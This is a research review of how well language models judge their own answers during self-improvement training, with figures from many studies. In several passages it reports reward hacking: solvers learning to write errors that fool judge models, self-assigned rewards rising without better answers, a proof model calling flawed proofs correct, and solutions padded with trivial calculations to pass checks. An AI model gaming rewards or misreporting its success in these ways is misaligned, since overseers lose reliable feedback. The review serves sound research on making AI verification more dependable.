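The loop helped less on mathematics. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on its own verdicts for 20,000 problems from a public collection of reasoning tasks, some of which have no answer that a program can check. Accuracy rose from 75.8 to 77.4 per cent on MATH-500 and did not improve on GSM8K. They attribute this to the model's inability to tell sound reasoning from plausible but faulty reasoning, although a mismatch between the training problems and the tests could also explain it.

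### Which results show a better verifier

The strongest evidence that a model can get better at verifying without being trained to verify comes from the invented facts, where the training text supplied the knowledge the model lacked. For training loops in which the model produces its own feedback, the only evidence is a three-point rise in agreement with human rankings and one round of improvement on logic puzzles that the model had trained on.

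| Study | What the model judged | Evidence of a better verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Fixed responses ranked by people | Yes, a small rise after earlier training on human rankings |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Human-ranked responses and the initial model's responses | Yes, but the method trains judging directly |
| Song and colleagues | Its own current answers | None, since a shrinking gap fits an unchanged verifier |
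| Sun and colleagues | Its own current answers | None, since the measure improves along with the solver |
| Davidson and colleagues | Supplied right and wrong statements | Yes, from new text that contained the facts |
| Chen and colleagues | Another model's solutions, and its own at 1.5B | Mixed on the other model's solutions, none on its own |
| Qi and colleagues | Solutions to the training puzzles | Yes, after one round, with little benefit in later rounds |

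## Why models accept their own wrong answers

When a model checks its own answer, it can repeat the mistake that produced the answer. If it miscalculated 17 × 4 as 58 while solving 17 × 24, that step may look just as plausible when it rereads the solution. Models do this before any training on their own verdicts, and such training can make it worse.

### Verdicts on the same model and its relatives

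Lu and colleagues, who introduced verifier gain, used 37 models as solvers and verifiers. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Sixteen were base models, and the other 21 were trained further to follow instructions or to reason. The nine tasks included school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication and factual questions. Each verifier reasoned in writing, then judged answers from itself, other models in its family and models in other families.

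Among the 21 further-trained models, better solvers gave more accurate verdicts overall. However, they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, and of those from other models in their family, than weaker solvers did. They accepted a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families. Filtering brought the smallest gain when a model judged its own answers, and better solvers gained no more from it than weaker ones. In both Qwen families, reasoning training made models accept a larger share of their own wrong answers but also made them more useful as judges of other families.

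Bias towards familiar answers is only one possible explanation. When a strong model judges itself, it is checking a strong solver, whose remaining errors tend to be harder to detect, whereas in the cross-family test every verifier checks a broad mix of solvers. A strong solver also has less to gain from filtering. Lu and colleagues propose a third explanation, that some models already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer detectable errors for a second check to find. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 per cent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the two older families.

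Measuring the similarity between models' solutions comes closer to isolating the bias. For 12 models, Lu and colleagues converted each solution into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how close the solver's and verifier's vectors were on the same problems. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, whether or not the two models were from the same family. Between families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. The analysis left out self-verification, so applying the trend to a model's own answers is a small extrapolation. The family labels are also imprecise, because DeepSeek built the DeepSeek models in this study on Qwen models.

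*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives similar evidence for graded scores. Judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the relationship remained after controlling for the models' accuracy.

### Self-preference and shared weakness

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right to do so. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers to distinguish correct self-preference from mistaken self-preference. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders. On MATH-500 pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97 per cent of the time when it preferred its own answer. But it also preferred its own answer in 86 per cent of the pairs where that answer was wrong. Such pairs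 were rare, so they made up only a small share of the cases in which it preferred itself.

The 86 per cent does not show that the model favours answers because they are its own. The problems it gets wrong are the ones it understands least, so it might also accept other models' wrong answers to them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this. Whenever a judge had answered wrongly, the researchers replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to compare again. The excess in the table is how much more often the judge chose its own wrong answer than the substitute.

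| Judge and task | Chose own wrong answer (%) | Excess over the substitute (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-500 | 28.3 | −2.1 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | 67.6 | 17.1 | 66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7 | −12.6 | 210 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The rest came from judges that could not recognise a wrong answer, whoever had written it. Zhang's test on code supports this, since a second strong model judged DeepSeek's programs about as inaccurately as DeepSeek did. Some self-preference remains, particularly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and in the larger Qwen models. However, the MATH-500 figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 questions.

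Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts independent judges' scores from the scores a model gives its own responses. By this measure, reasoning models also prefer their own responses. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the paper's tasks, the measured preference shrank by 68 to 83 per cent.

The two groups seem to disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, while Roytburg and colleagues found that it only sometimes reduced the excess and increased it in Qwen models. The results are compatible if reasoning helps a judge reject wrong answers in general but does little to reduce the small excess specific to its own answers.

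The control removes errors that a judge would accept from any solver, but those errors still matter for reinforcement learning. A judge that accepts 398 as the answer to 17 × 24 from every solver is impartial, but it still rewards a wrong answer. The finding also implies that using another model as the judge will help only if that model can recognise the errors.

### Self-play with a hidden answer key

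Zhou's July 2026 hidden-anchor study tracked these false acceptances through training. In each of two iterations, a solver wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions, and a judge scored them without an answer key. DPO then raised the probability of accepted answers relative to rejected ones. Zhou checked the results against the hidden answer key on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. The main result is for Qwen3-4B.

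| Measure | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers accepted | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Accuracy | 0.209 | about 0.20 |
| FPR | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Youden's J | 0.313 | 0.059 |

The identity for the judge–truth gap confirms the first acceptance rate. J and FPR imply a TPR of 0.964, so

gap = 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507.

Adding the accuracy of 0.209 gives 0.716, as reported. The same calculation for the second column gives about 0.92 instead of 0.938, so those figures may not all come from the same runs. The discrepancy is small compared with the rise from 0.716 to 0.938. TPR stayed at about 0.96, so nearly all the additional answers accepted were wrong.

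In a control, Zhou kept the training algorithm the same but rewarded answers that matched the true solution. The inflation did not occur, so the judge's reward caused it. Accuracy also stayed flat in the control, so even perfect feedback taught the solver little in this set-up. The experiment therefore shows that training can raise a self-assigned reward without improving the answers, but not that the false verdicts prevented an improvement.

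The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, which explains where such inflation is possible. For this solver the limit was about 0.80, and the gap after self-play was about 0.74. In an audit of 128 questions, the final gap was 87 per cent of its maximum for both a 4B and a 14B model. The gap was smaller for the 14B model (0.53, against 0.61 for the 4B model), but that does not show that it was a better judge, because it also made fewer mistakes.

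The low accuracy was partly due to the experiment's design. Zhou disabled the solver's reasoning mode and asked for short structured answers, although Qwen3-4B solves 93 per cent of these questions when it can reason. With reasoning, the gap was only about 0.09, and slightly negative on TruthfulQA. The main result is therefore a poor guide to how a strong solver behaves on easy questions.

Inflation can be as large on hard questions, even when the solver can reason. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench and use its own verdicts to select among them. With one program per problem, the share it accepted was 0.20 higher than the share that passed the hidden tests. With 16 to choose from, the gap was 0.59, while the share of selected programs that passed rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. No training took place, so selecting answers that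 the judge accepts is enough to produce the inflation.

Zhou's paper is a single-author preprint that used short training runs and solvers of at most 14 billion parameters. A repeat with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in both roles produced inflation in three of five seeds. Experiments by Lu and colleagues and by Roytburg and colleagues independently support the finding that models accept many of their own wrong answers before training. Neither group trained models on the verdicts, so their experiments do not replicate the rise.

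### Judges from other families

If one judge accepted a wrong answer only because of a quirk, an unrelated judge would reject it. To check for this, Zhou gave the answers written after self-play to judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The ensemble still accepted an average of 65 per cent of the wrong answers across three runs, and 55 per cent in the most favourable run. In that run, the ensemble's J fell from 0.31 before self-play to 0.09 after it. A 14B Qwen judge accepted 77 per cent of the wrong answers.

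Shared mistakes account for only part of the ensemble's failure. If the three judges had erred independently, they would still have unanimously accepted 47 per cent of the wrong answers in that run, 8 points fewer than they did. The larger problem was that each judge alone accepted most of the wrong answers. Even the strictest had an FPR of 0.57, and adding the other two barely lowered it.

Training with the ensemble's unanimous approval as the reward did not help. The share of wrong answers the ensemble accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent, and the share accepted by a 14B judge that played no part in the reward rose from 56 to 85 per cent. The solver had apparently learned to write errors that look plausible to language models in general. Training a Qwen solver against a Llama judge alone also left a gap of 0.40.

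An ensemble of judges can still be useful before any optimisation. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs with reasoning, the strictest of three judges accepted 26 per cent of the wrong ones. Requiring all three to accept a program lowered this to 16 per cent, though it would have fallen to 7 per cent if the judges' errors had been independent.

Two studies of larger panels put a number on this loss. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. The panel therefore carries about as much information as

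k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13 = 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. On two related datasets, the best judge was clearly more accurate than the panel. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. These figures probably overstate the judges' error rate, because the reference was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. However, a test on pairs of model responses gave almost the same number of effective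 judges, 2.0.

More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench 2. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Together, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Five small open-weight models, each run with two prompts, produced ten sets of verdicts that had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

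A more independent panel is not necessarily more accurate, though. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and open-weight judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right on only 91.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 93.3 per cent for the majority of the three frontier models. Hossain and colleagues also found that frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did, so choosing judges from different companies does not ensure variety. Neither panel study trained a solver against its judges, and Zhou's results suggest that such training would make the judges' agreement even less reliable.

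### Answering before judging

Zhou attributes the false acceptances to anchoring, the influence of a proposed answer on the judge that reads it. A judge given "17 × 4 = 58, so the total is 398" can rate the argument as plausible without calculating 17 × 4. Even when Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain, its FPR on answers from the trained solver was 0.719.

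Other kinds of anchor also influence judges. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight judges gave different scores when the prompt included an earlier rating that was in fact random. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect.

Zhou's remedy changes the procedure instead of the instruction:

1. The judge receives the problem and the proposed answer.
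2. It writes its own answer before making any comparison.
3. A program accepts the proposed answer only if the two match.

On the same 128 questions, this commit-first rule lowered the FPR from 0.719 to 0.012. Only about 90 of the answers were wrong, so 0.012 corresponds to a single false acceptance. In a stricter version, the judge never sees the proposed answer. On the full test set, this version had an FPR of 0.010 to 0.012, accepted 97 per cent of correct answers and had a J of 0.96.

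The rule works because the judge now accepts a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer itself. It accepts 398 only if it also calculates 398, and rejects it if it makes a different mistake and gets 418. If the judge's answers are independent of the proposed one and it solves a share b of the problems, its FPR cannot exceed 1 − b. For Qwen3-4B, b = 0.93, so the limit is 0.07. The measured FPR is far lower because most of the judge's errors do not match the solver's. The limit also supports the anchoring explanation, since a judge that solved the problems independently with that accuracy could not have an FPR of 0.719.

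Using the stricter version as the training reward prevented inflation. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds, and the upper confidence bound on its false acceptance rate was 1 per cent. Accuracy stayed flat, as it had when training used the true answers as the reward.

These tests do not fully separate the effect of committing to an answer from the effect of reasoning. A judge that commits to the right answer 97 per cent of the time must be reasoning, because the same model solves only about 20 to 30 per cent of the problems without it. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved the problems could write 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256. Giving the ordinary judge the same limit would show how much of the improvement comes from the order of the steps. Lu and colleagues' verifiers reasoned before their verdicts and still tended to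 accept wrong answers like their own, which suggests that room to reason is not enough.

This remedy requires the judge to solve the problem again to verify an answer. A judge that cannot solve the problem will usually reject a correct answer, even one that would have been easy to check. For a Sudoku puzzle, the judge has to fill in the whole grid again instead of looking for repeated numbers. The comparison also requires a single answer that a program can match, which excludes most open-ended writing and puzzles with many solutions.

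A solver and a judge can make the same errors even when neither sees the other's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which the answers of one model, the judge, served as the key for grading other models. The grades were too high for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from its own family, because the judge and the graded model sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Models more accurate than the judge received grades that were too low.

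In a closed loop, the solver and the judge are equally able unless the judge has more room to reason. When they are equally able, the chance that the judge's committed answer matches a proposed one is the probability that the model gives that answer. Suppose the model answers 17 × 24 with 398 half the time and with 408, the correct answer, 30 per cent of the time. The judge would accept 398 half the time and 408 only 30 per cent of the time. Because the reward is agreement between two of the model's own answers, it favours a common answer even when that answer is wrong, as majority voting does.

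Zhou's GSM8K experiments avoided this problem because the judge could reason and the solver could not. The code experiment is a better test of self-verification because Qwen3-1.7B reasoned as both solver and judge. In that experiment, committing first increased the gap with 16 candidates from 0.59 to 0.64, but reduced it from 0.38 to 0.23 when an 8B model judged the same programs.

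## Training a model to verify itself

Training can also improve a model's verdicts by rewarding correct ones directly. The reward depends on labels showing which verdicts are correct, and the source of those labels determines how much we can infer from a result about a closed loop.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Chen and colleagues, who found that training a model only to solve problems did not reliably improve its verdicts, also tried the reverse. They trained the same three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps on verdicts alone. Each step works as follows:

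1. The current model writes eight answers to each of 128 problems from DAPO-Math-17K.
2. A program compares the answers with the answer key and labels each one right or wrong.
3. The program discards malformed and overlong answers, and drops any problem on which all eight answers are wrong.
4. From the rest it selects 128 answers to varied problems, half of them right and half wrong.
5. The model judges each selected answer several times. A verdict earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the weights.

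The balancing in step 4 matters because most answers are wrong early in training. If 80 per cent were wrong, a verifier that rejected everything would earn an average reward of 0.8. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the average reward is balanced accuracy, so training directly maximises Youden's J on the model's own answers.

The table shows verdict accuracy on solutions written by a different model, and solving accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

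| Model | Verdicts before | Verdicts after verification training | Solving after verification training | Solving after solution-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 62.3 | 21.7 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 65.7 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 69.5 | 38.4 | 38.9 |

Verdicts became more accurate at every model size, but the advantage over solution-only training shrank from 16.4 points for the smallest model to 10.5 for the middle one and 0.7 for the largest. Some of the 1.5B model's gain may come from learning to write readable verdicts, since it started below 50 per cent. Its verdicts on its own answers also became much more accurate. Adding them to a majority vote raised accuracy from 55.2 to 56.4 per cent on MATH-500 and from 25.8 to 27.2 per cent on OlympiadBench. After solution-only training, adding the verdicts had lowered the MATH-500 score.

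The effect on solving is more surprising, because the training never rewarded a solution. The models also wrote less, with the 7B model averaging 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 after solution-only training. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that recognises its errors writes fewer checks that change nothing. The model may also often solve the problem again to judge an answer, in which case rewarding the verdict indirectly rewards solving. Solution-only training is a weak baseline for the smallest model, raising its majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 only from 52.2 to 54.2 per cent. The 7B model did worse on AIME 2025 after verification training, scoring 11.7 per cent against 18.1.

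Alternating between solution training and verification training gave the best averages for the 1.5B and 7B models, while the 3B model did about equally well with verification training alone. The model trains on solutions for a number of steps, then on verdicts about the answers it has just written, and then returns to solutions. The 1.5B, 3B and 7B models averaged 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 per cent with this method, which is 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points above solution-only training. Combining both rewards in every step gave lower averages of 21.1, 28.5 and 37.2 per cent. Gains of one or two points could reflect variation between training runs, and the 3B model scored lower on two of the six benchmarks.

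### Imitating a better-informed copy

A right-or-wrong label can teach a model to reject 398 as the answer to 17 × 24, but not to find the multiplication error that produced it. Wu and Raghunathan address this with Self-Trained Verification. Their method uses the fact that a model can often locate an error by comparing its work with a correct solution, even if it misses the error without one.

The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the problem, the proposed answer and a reference solution, while the student's prompt leaves out the reference. The student writes a verdict and a comment, and at every token training moves its probability distribution towards the teacher's. For example, the student might write "The error is in the" and then split its probability evenly between "first" and "second" product. The teacher's reference shows that the second product,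 17 × 4, is 68, so the teacher gives "second" a probability of 0.95, and the update makes "second" more likely for the student too. The training objective also includes a reward for correct verdicts, like that of Chen and colleagues. After training, the student verifies answers without reference solutions.

In testing, the verifier and a solver revised answers together for up to 20 rounds. Both were based on Qwen3-8B, and the problems were new ones from DAPO that this model rarely or never solved. On problems with a solve rate between 0 and 20 per cent, final accuracy was 27.4 per cent with the trained verifier and 20.6 per cent with an untrained one. On problems that the model had failed in all 32 initial attempts, the trained verifier roughly doubled accuracy, to 5.5 per cent. Without a verifier, the larger Qwen3-32B scored 17.8 per cent on the first set and 2.7 per cent on the second.

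Gains were larger on science questions than on mathematics. Accuracy on the hardest science set was 1.5 per cent without a verifier, 2.1 with an untrained verifier and 21.0 with a trained one. The multiple-choice format may explain some of the difference from mathematics, because every correct rejection rules out an option, so a solver can reach the right answer by elimination even if the verifier's comments are uninformative.

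Training improved both the verifier's verdicts and its comments. When the trained and untrained verifiers had accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained verifier were three to five times as likely to be correct. Better solutions account for part of this, but solving accuracy at most roughly doubled, so the verdicts must have improved too. To measure the effect of the comments alone, Wu and Raghunathan replaced all verdicts with true ones. The untrained verifier's comments then raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with only stating that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained verifier's comments raised it by another 3.2 points.

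Rewarding correct verdicts without the imitation helped only slightly. Chen and colleagues use a similar method, so better verdicts on ordinary problems may do little to help a solver correct its answers to very hard ones.

#### Putting the verifier in the solver's training loop

Wu and Raghunathan next trained a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. The solver answered a problem, read the frozen verifier's comments and revised its answer, and it earned a reward if the final answer matched the key. The training also improved the solver's first attempts, made before it read any comments. Their accuracy rose from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent on the hard problems and from 10.7 to 14.7 per cent on the hardest, while more RLVR brought no gain.

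Most of this improvement did not depend on the trained verifier. In an ablation that used no reference solution, the solver wrote its own comments.

| Training | First attempt (%) | After 20 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| With the solver's own comments | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| With the trained verifier's comments | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The solver's own comments produced 81 per cent of the gain on first attempts and 70 per cent of the gain after 20 rounds. The paper labels this condition as free of oracle solutions, but the answer key still set the reward. A misleading comment could therefore waste an attempt without causing a wrong answer to be rewarded. The experiment shows that self-written criticism can be useful as context for a revision. This use requires much less accuracy than using the criticism as the reward.

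#### Right verdict, wrong reason

In some of the paper's examples, the untrained verifier correctly rejects an answer, but its reasoning makes no sense. One problem asks how many triples of whole numbers a, b and c from 1 to 5 make (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) not divisible by 4. The solver answers 54, but the correct answer is 48. The verifier rejects 54, then recalculates the answer as 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 and concludes that 54 is right. On a problem about a slow watch, it rejects a wrong answer, then approves every step that led to that answer.

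These would count as successes if only the verdicts were scored, although a solver that followed the comments would keep its wrong answer. Training made the verifier's comments more useful on average, but they are still unreliable. In the problem about triples, the trained verifier correctly points to the divisibility cases but contradicts itself by describing two factors as even "but not both divisible by 2". In the watch problem, it calls a figure of 140 hours incorrect and then gives 140 hours as the correct figure.

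#### Training the reader of the criticism

*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* builds on the method of Hübotter and colleagues, which turns feedback in the prompt into a training signal for each token. It adds a step that trains the model to give correct answers higher probability and wrong answers lower probability after reading the feedback. Program tests or answer keys are used to label the answers as correct or wrong.

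As the solver improved, the difference between the signals for right and wrong programs grew with this extra training but shrank without it. The method also worked when Qwen3-8B criticised its own science answers, raising average accuracy to 78.1 per cent, compared with 74.9 without the extra training. However, the critic received no training, and its prompt contained the correct option. The method did worse than ordinary RLVR on mathematics, where the paper suggests that imprecise criticism may reinforce faulty steps.

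### Verifying proofs without reference solutions

A proof has no final answer that a program can check, so the reward for writing one has to come from a judgement of its reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that both writes and judges proofs.

They began with 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier reads a problem and proof, lists any faults and gives a score. Its reward for the score is

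1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

A verifier could earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof a 0 for an invented reason. To prevent this, the mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses, and Shao, Luo and colleagues used these scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the stated faults exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward is then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. On held-out proofs, this raised the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. These ratings may overstate the improvement because the verifier was trained to increase them. When Wu and Raghunathan tried this approach on Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.2 in place of the meta-verifier, it had little effect.

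#### A reward for honest self-assessment

The verifier then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. When asked to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, this model tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues therefore rewarded both parts of the response:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of the self-analysis.

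A response in the wrong format earns nothing. With a self-analysis of perfect quality, the formula gives these rewards.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model scores itself 1 | Model scores itself 0.5 | Model scores itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A model that reports that its proof has failed receives a reward of 0.24 instead of 0, but a proof that the verifier accepts brings a much higher reward. The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only if the verifier is right. If the verifier gives a flawed proof a 1, a model that correctly scores its proof 0 receives 0.76, while a model that scores it 1 receives the full 1.00.

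#### Replacing human labels

As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labels. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the mathematicians as the source of labels. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and meta-verification checks every analysis that reports a fault. If enough analyses agree on the lowest score and pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault passes the check, the proof gets a 1. The procedure discards unclear cases.

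Analysing each proof many times can catch errors that the verifier notices only some of the time. If each analysis has a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of 16 independent analyses finds it is 97 per cent. The next verifier is then trained on this label to find the flaw in a single attempt. But if the verifier never notices a certain kind of error, more attempts will not help, and a proof with that error enters the training data as correct.

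Of these methods, this one comes closest to addressing the bootstrapping question, because labels from one verifier train its successor. Shao, Luo and colleagues state that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures. They also do not report the verifier's accuracy after each round, so f(t+1) cannot be compared with f(t).

The evidence for accurate self-assessment is partly circular. On 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the proofs the model scored highest among its own attempts also received higher scores from the verifier. Because training had rewarded the model for agreeing with the verifier, this result shows that the training worked, but not that either score was right.

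Expert marking is better evidence. For three competitions, one model wrote, judged and revised a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or 16 rounds were over. Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proof for each problem. They judged 20 of the 24 problems fully solved, including five of the six from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model typically identified real faults in its proofs. This suggests that verification has high precision when it uses a lot of computing power. But the mathematicians marked only the highest-scoring proof for each problem, so the results don't show the false-positive rate of a single check or whether it changed during training.

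### Larger models in 2026

DeepSeek extended the approach beyond mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. To train them on tasks that a program cannot check, DeepSeek has the same network write responses and judge them against a rubric. Reinforcement learning trains both skills together, using a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but its description of the method does not report how often they are right.

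*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) measures a trained verifier on proofs in general, not specifically the model's own. A meta-verifier rewards the 35-billion-parameter verifier by comparing its analysis with expert judgements. The verifier judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable. If a single pass accepted 98 per cent of correct proofs and 70 per cent of flawed ones, and the passes were independent, eight passes would accept 85 per cent of correct proofs and 6 per cent of flawed ones. The real benefit would be smaller because repeated passes of one model share errors. The system's F1 score on held-out proofs was 82.1, well above GPT-5.5's.

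Labels can also come from Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a program can check. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter verifier on 10,264 proofs written in ordinary language, whose steps are labeled using Lean. The trained verifier then judges proofs without a formal check.

Some current models report their own success very accurately on Lean tasks. *AutoformBench* (2026) compared 2,969 final reports by nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, with independent grading. The reports matched the grading in 2,959 cases (99.7 per cent), and the other ten were false claims of success. The false-positive rate, however, depends on how many submissions failed. Ten false claims would be 1 per cent of 1,000 failures but 20 per cent of 50. A model that can run Lean before it reports can also rely on Lean's output, so these results are weak evidence about unaided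 self-verification. They come from finished models, so they do not show how training changed the models' reports.

### Filtering by reasoning checks

In March 2026, Xinyu Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, reported steady improvement over five rounds of training on a model's own solutions. In each round, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem, and training kept those that passed four checks:

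- The final answer matches the answer key.
- SymPy, a computer-algebra library, confirms at least 80 per cent of the calculations that a parser can extract.
- A quantity does not change by more than half between distant steps.
- Counts are whole numbers and not negative.

The answer key and hand-written programs perform all of these checks. The model never judges a solution.

| Solutions kept for training | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after five rounds (%) |
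|---|---|---|
| One per problem, at random | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Those that match the majority answer | 80.5 | 85.1 |
| Those that match the answer key | 80.5 | 85.8 |
| Those that pass all four checks | 80.5 | 91.0 |

The only self-generated feedback in this comparison is the majority vote, which did nearly as well as the answer key.

The share of solutions with correct answers that passed the four checks started at 66 per cent and rose each round. These results correspond to a row of the checkpoint grid. The checks used the same rules in round 5 as in round 1, so the increase must come from the solutions. It cannot show that any verifier improved, because the checking programs did not learn and the model's verdicts were never measured.

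The rise in the pass rate may also overstate how much the reasoning improved. A solution with three correct calculations and one wrong one scores 75 per cent and fails. Adding a trivial correct calculation raises the score to 80 per cent, and the solution passes with the error still in it. By round 5, solutions in this condition contained an average of 5.8 readable calculations, compared with 4.4 when training had used only the answer key. In the same condition, 11.6 per cent of solutions contained none and passed the arithmetic check automatically.

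The programs' accuracy is only partly known. Xinyu Zhang inspected 100 rejected solutions and estimated that few were rejected by mistake, but did not estimate how many faulty solutions passed. The consistency rule could reject sound reasoning, for example when a shopper's remaining money falls from 50 to 20 dollars over several steps.

One measurement comes closer to the model's own judgement. In a variant, DPO trained the model to prefer solutions that passed every check over solutions that had the right answer but failed a check. The share of pairs on which training had shifted the model's probabilities towards the preferred solution rose from 46 to 63 per cent. This share measures how often the shift in token probabilities agrees with the checking programs; the model gives no verdicts. The training loss ended at 0.684, compared with 0.693 for a model with no preference, so the model learned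 only a slight distinction.

### What came from outside, and what transfers

| Method | What came from outside | Bearing on the bootstrapping question |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | An answer key for every judged answer | Verdicts can improve, but the key does the labelling |
| Wu and Raghunathan | Reference solutions and an answer key | Verdicts and comments improved in one round of training |
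| *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* | Program tests or answer keys | The model uses criticism better, but the critic is untrained |
| Shao, Luo and colleagues | Expert scores for proofs and analyses, except in the last two rounds | The closest to a closed loop, without accuracy figures for each round |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rubrics and a small set of human annotations | Unknown, because verdict accuracy is not given |
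| *AdvancedMathBench* | Expert judgements of proofs | Shows what supervised verification can achieve |
| Xinyu Zhang | An answer key, SymPy and hand-written rules | None, because programs judge the solutions |

A model trained to verify with outside labels can then verify similar problems without them. The verifiers of Chen and colleagues and of Wu and Raghunathan judged answers to test problems without seeing a key or a reference, and Wu and Raghunathan also removed test problems that closely resembled training ones. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier supplied the reward for new proofs that no person had scored, and mathematicians later confirmed that the final model could write correct proofs.

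Transfer to other subjects is less certain. Wu and Raghunathan got their science results by applying the same recipe to science questions with new reference solutions. This shows that the method works in both fields, but it doesn't show that a verifier trained on mathematics can judge science. Whether a verifier stays accurate as the solver trains against it is also largely untested. It may judge current unlabelled answers well and still fail on the errors that remain after that training, as happened to the judges in Zhou's self-play experiments. Wu and Raghunathan avoided this risk by keeping the answer key as the solver's reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on new proofs, but without accuracy figures for each round, it is unclear whether the automatic labels improved the verifier or only kept it from falling behind the solver.
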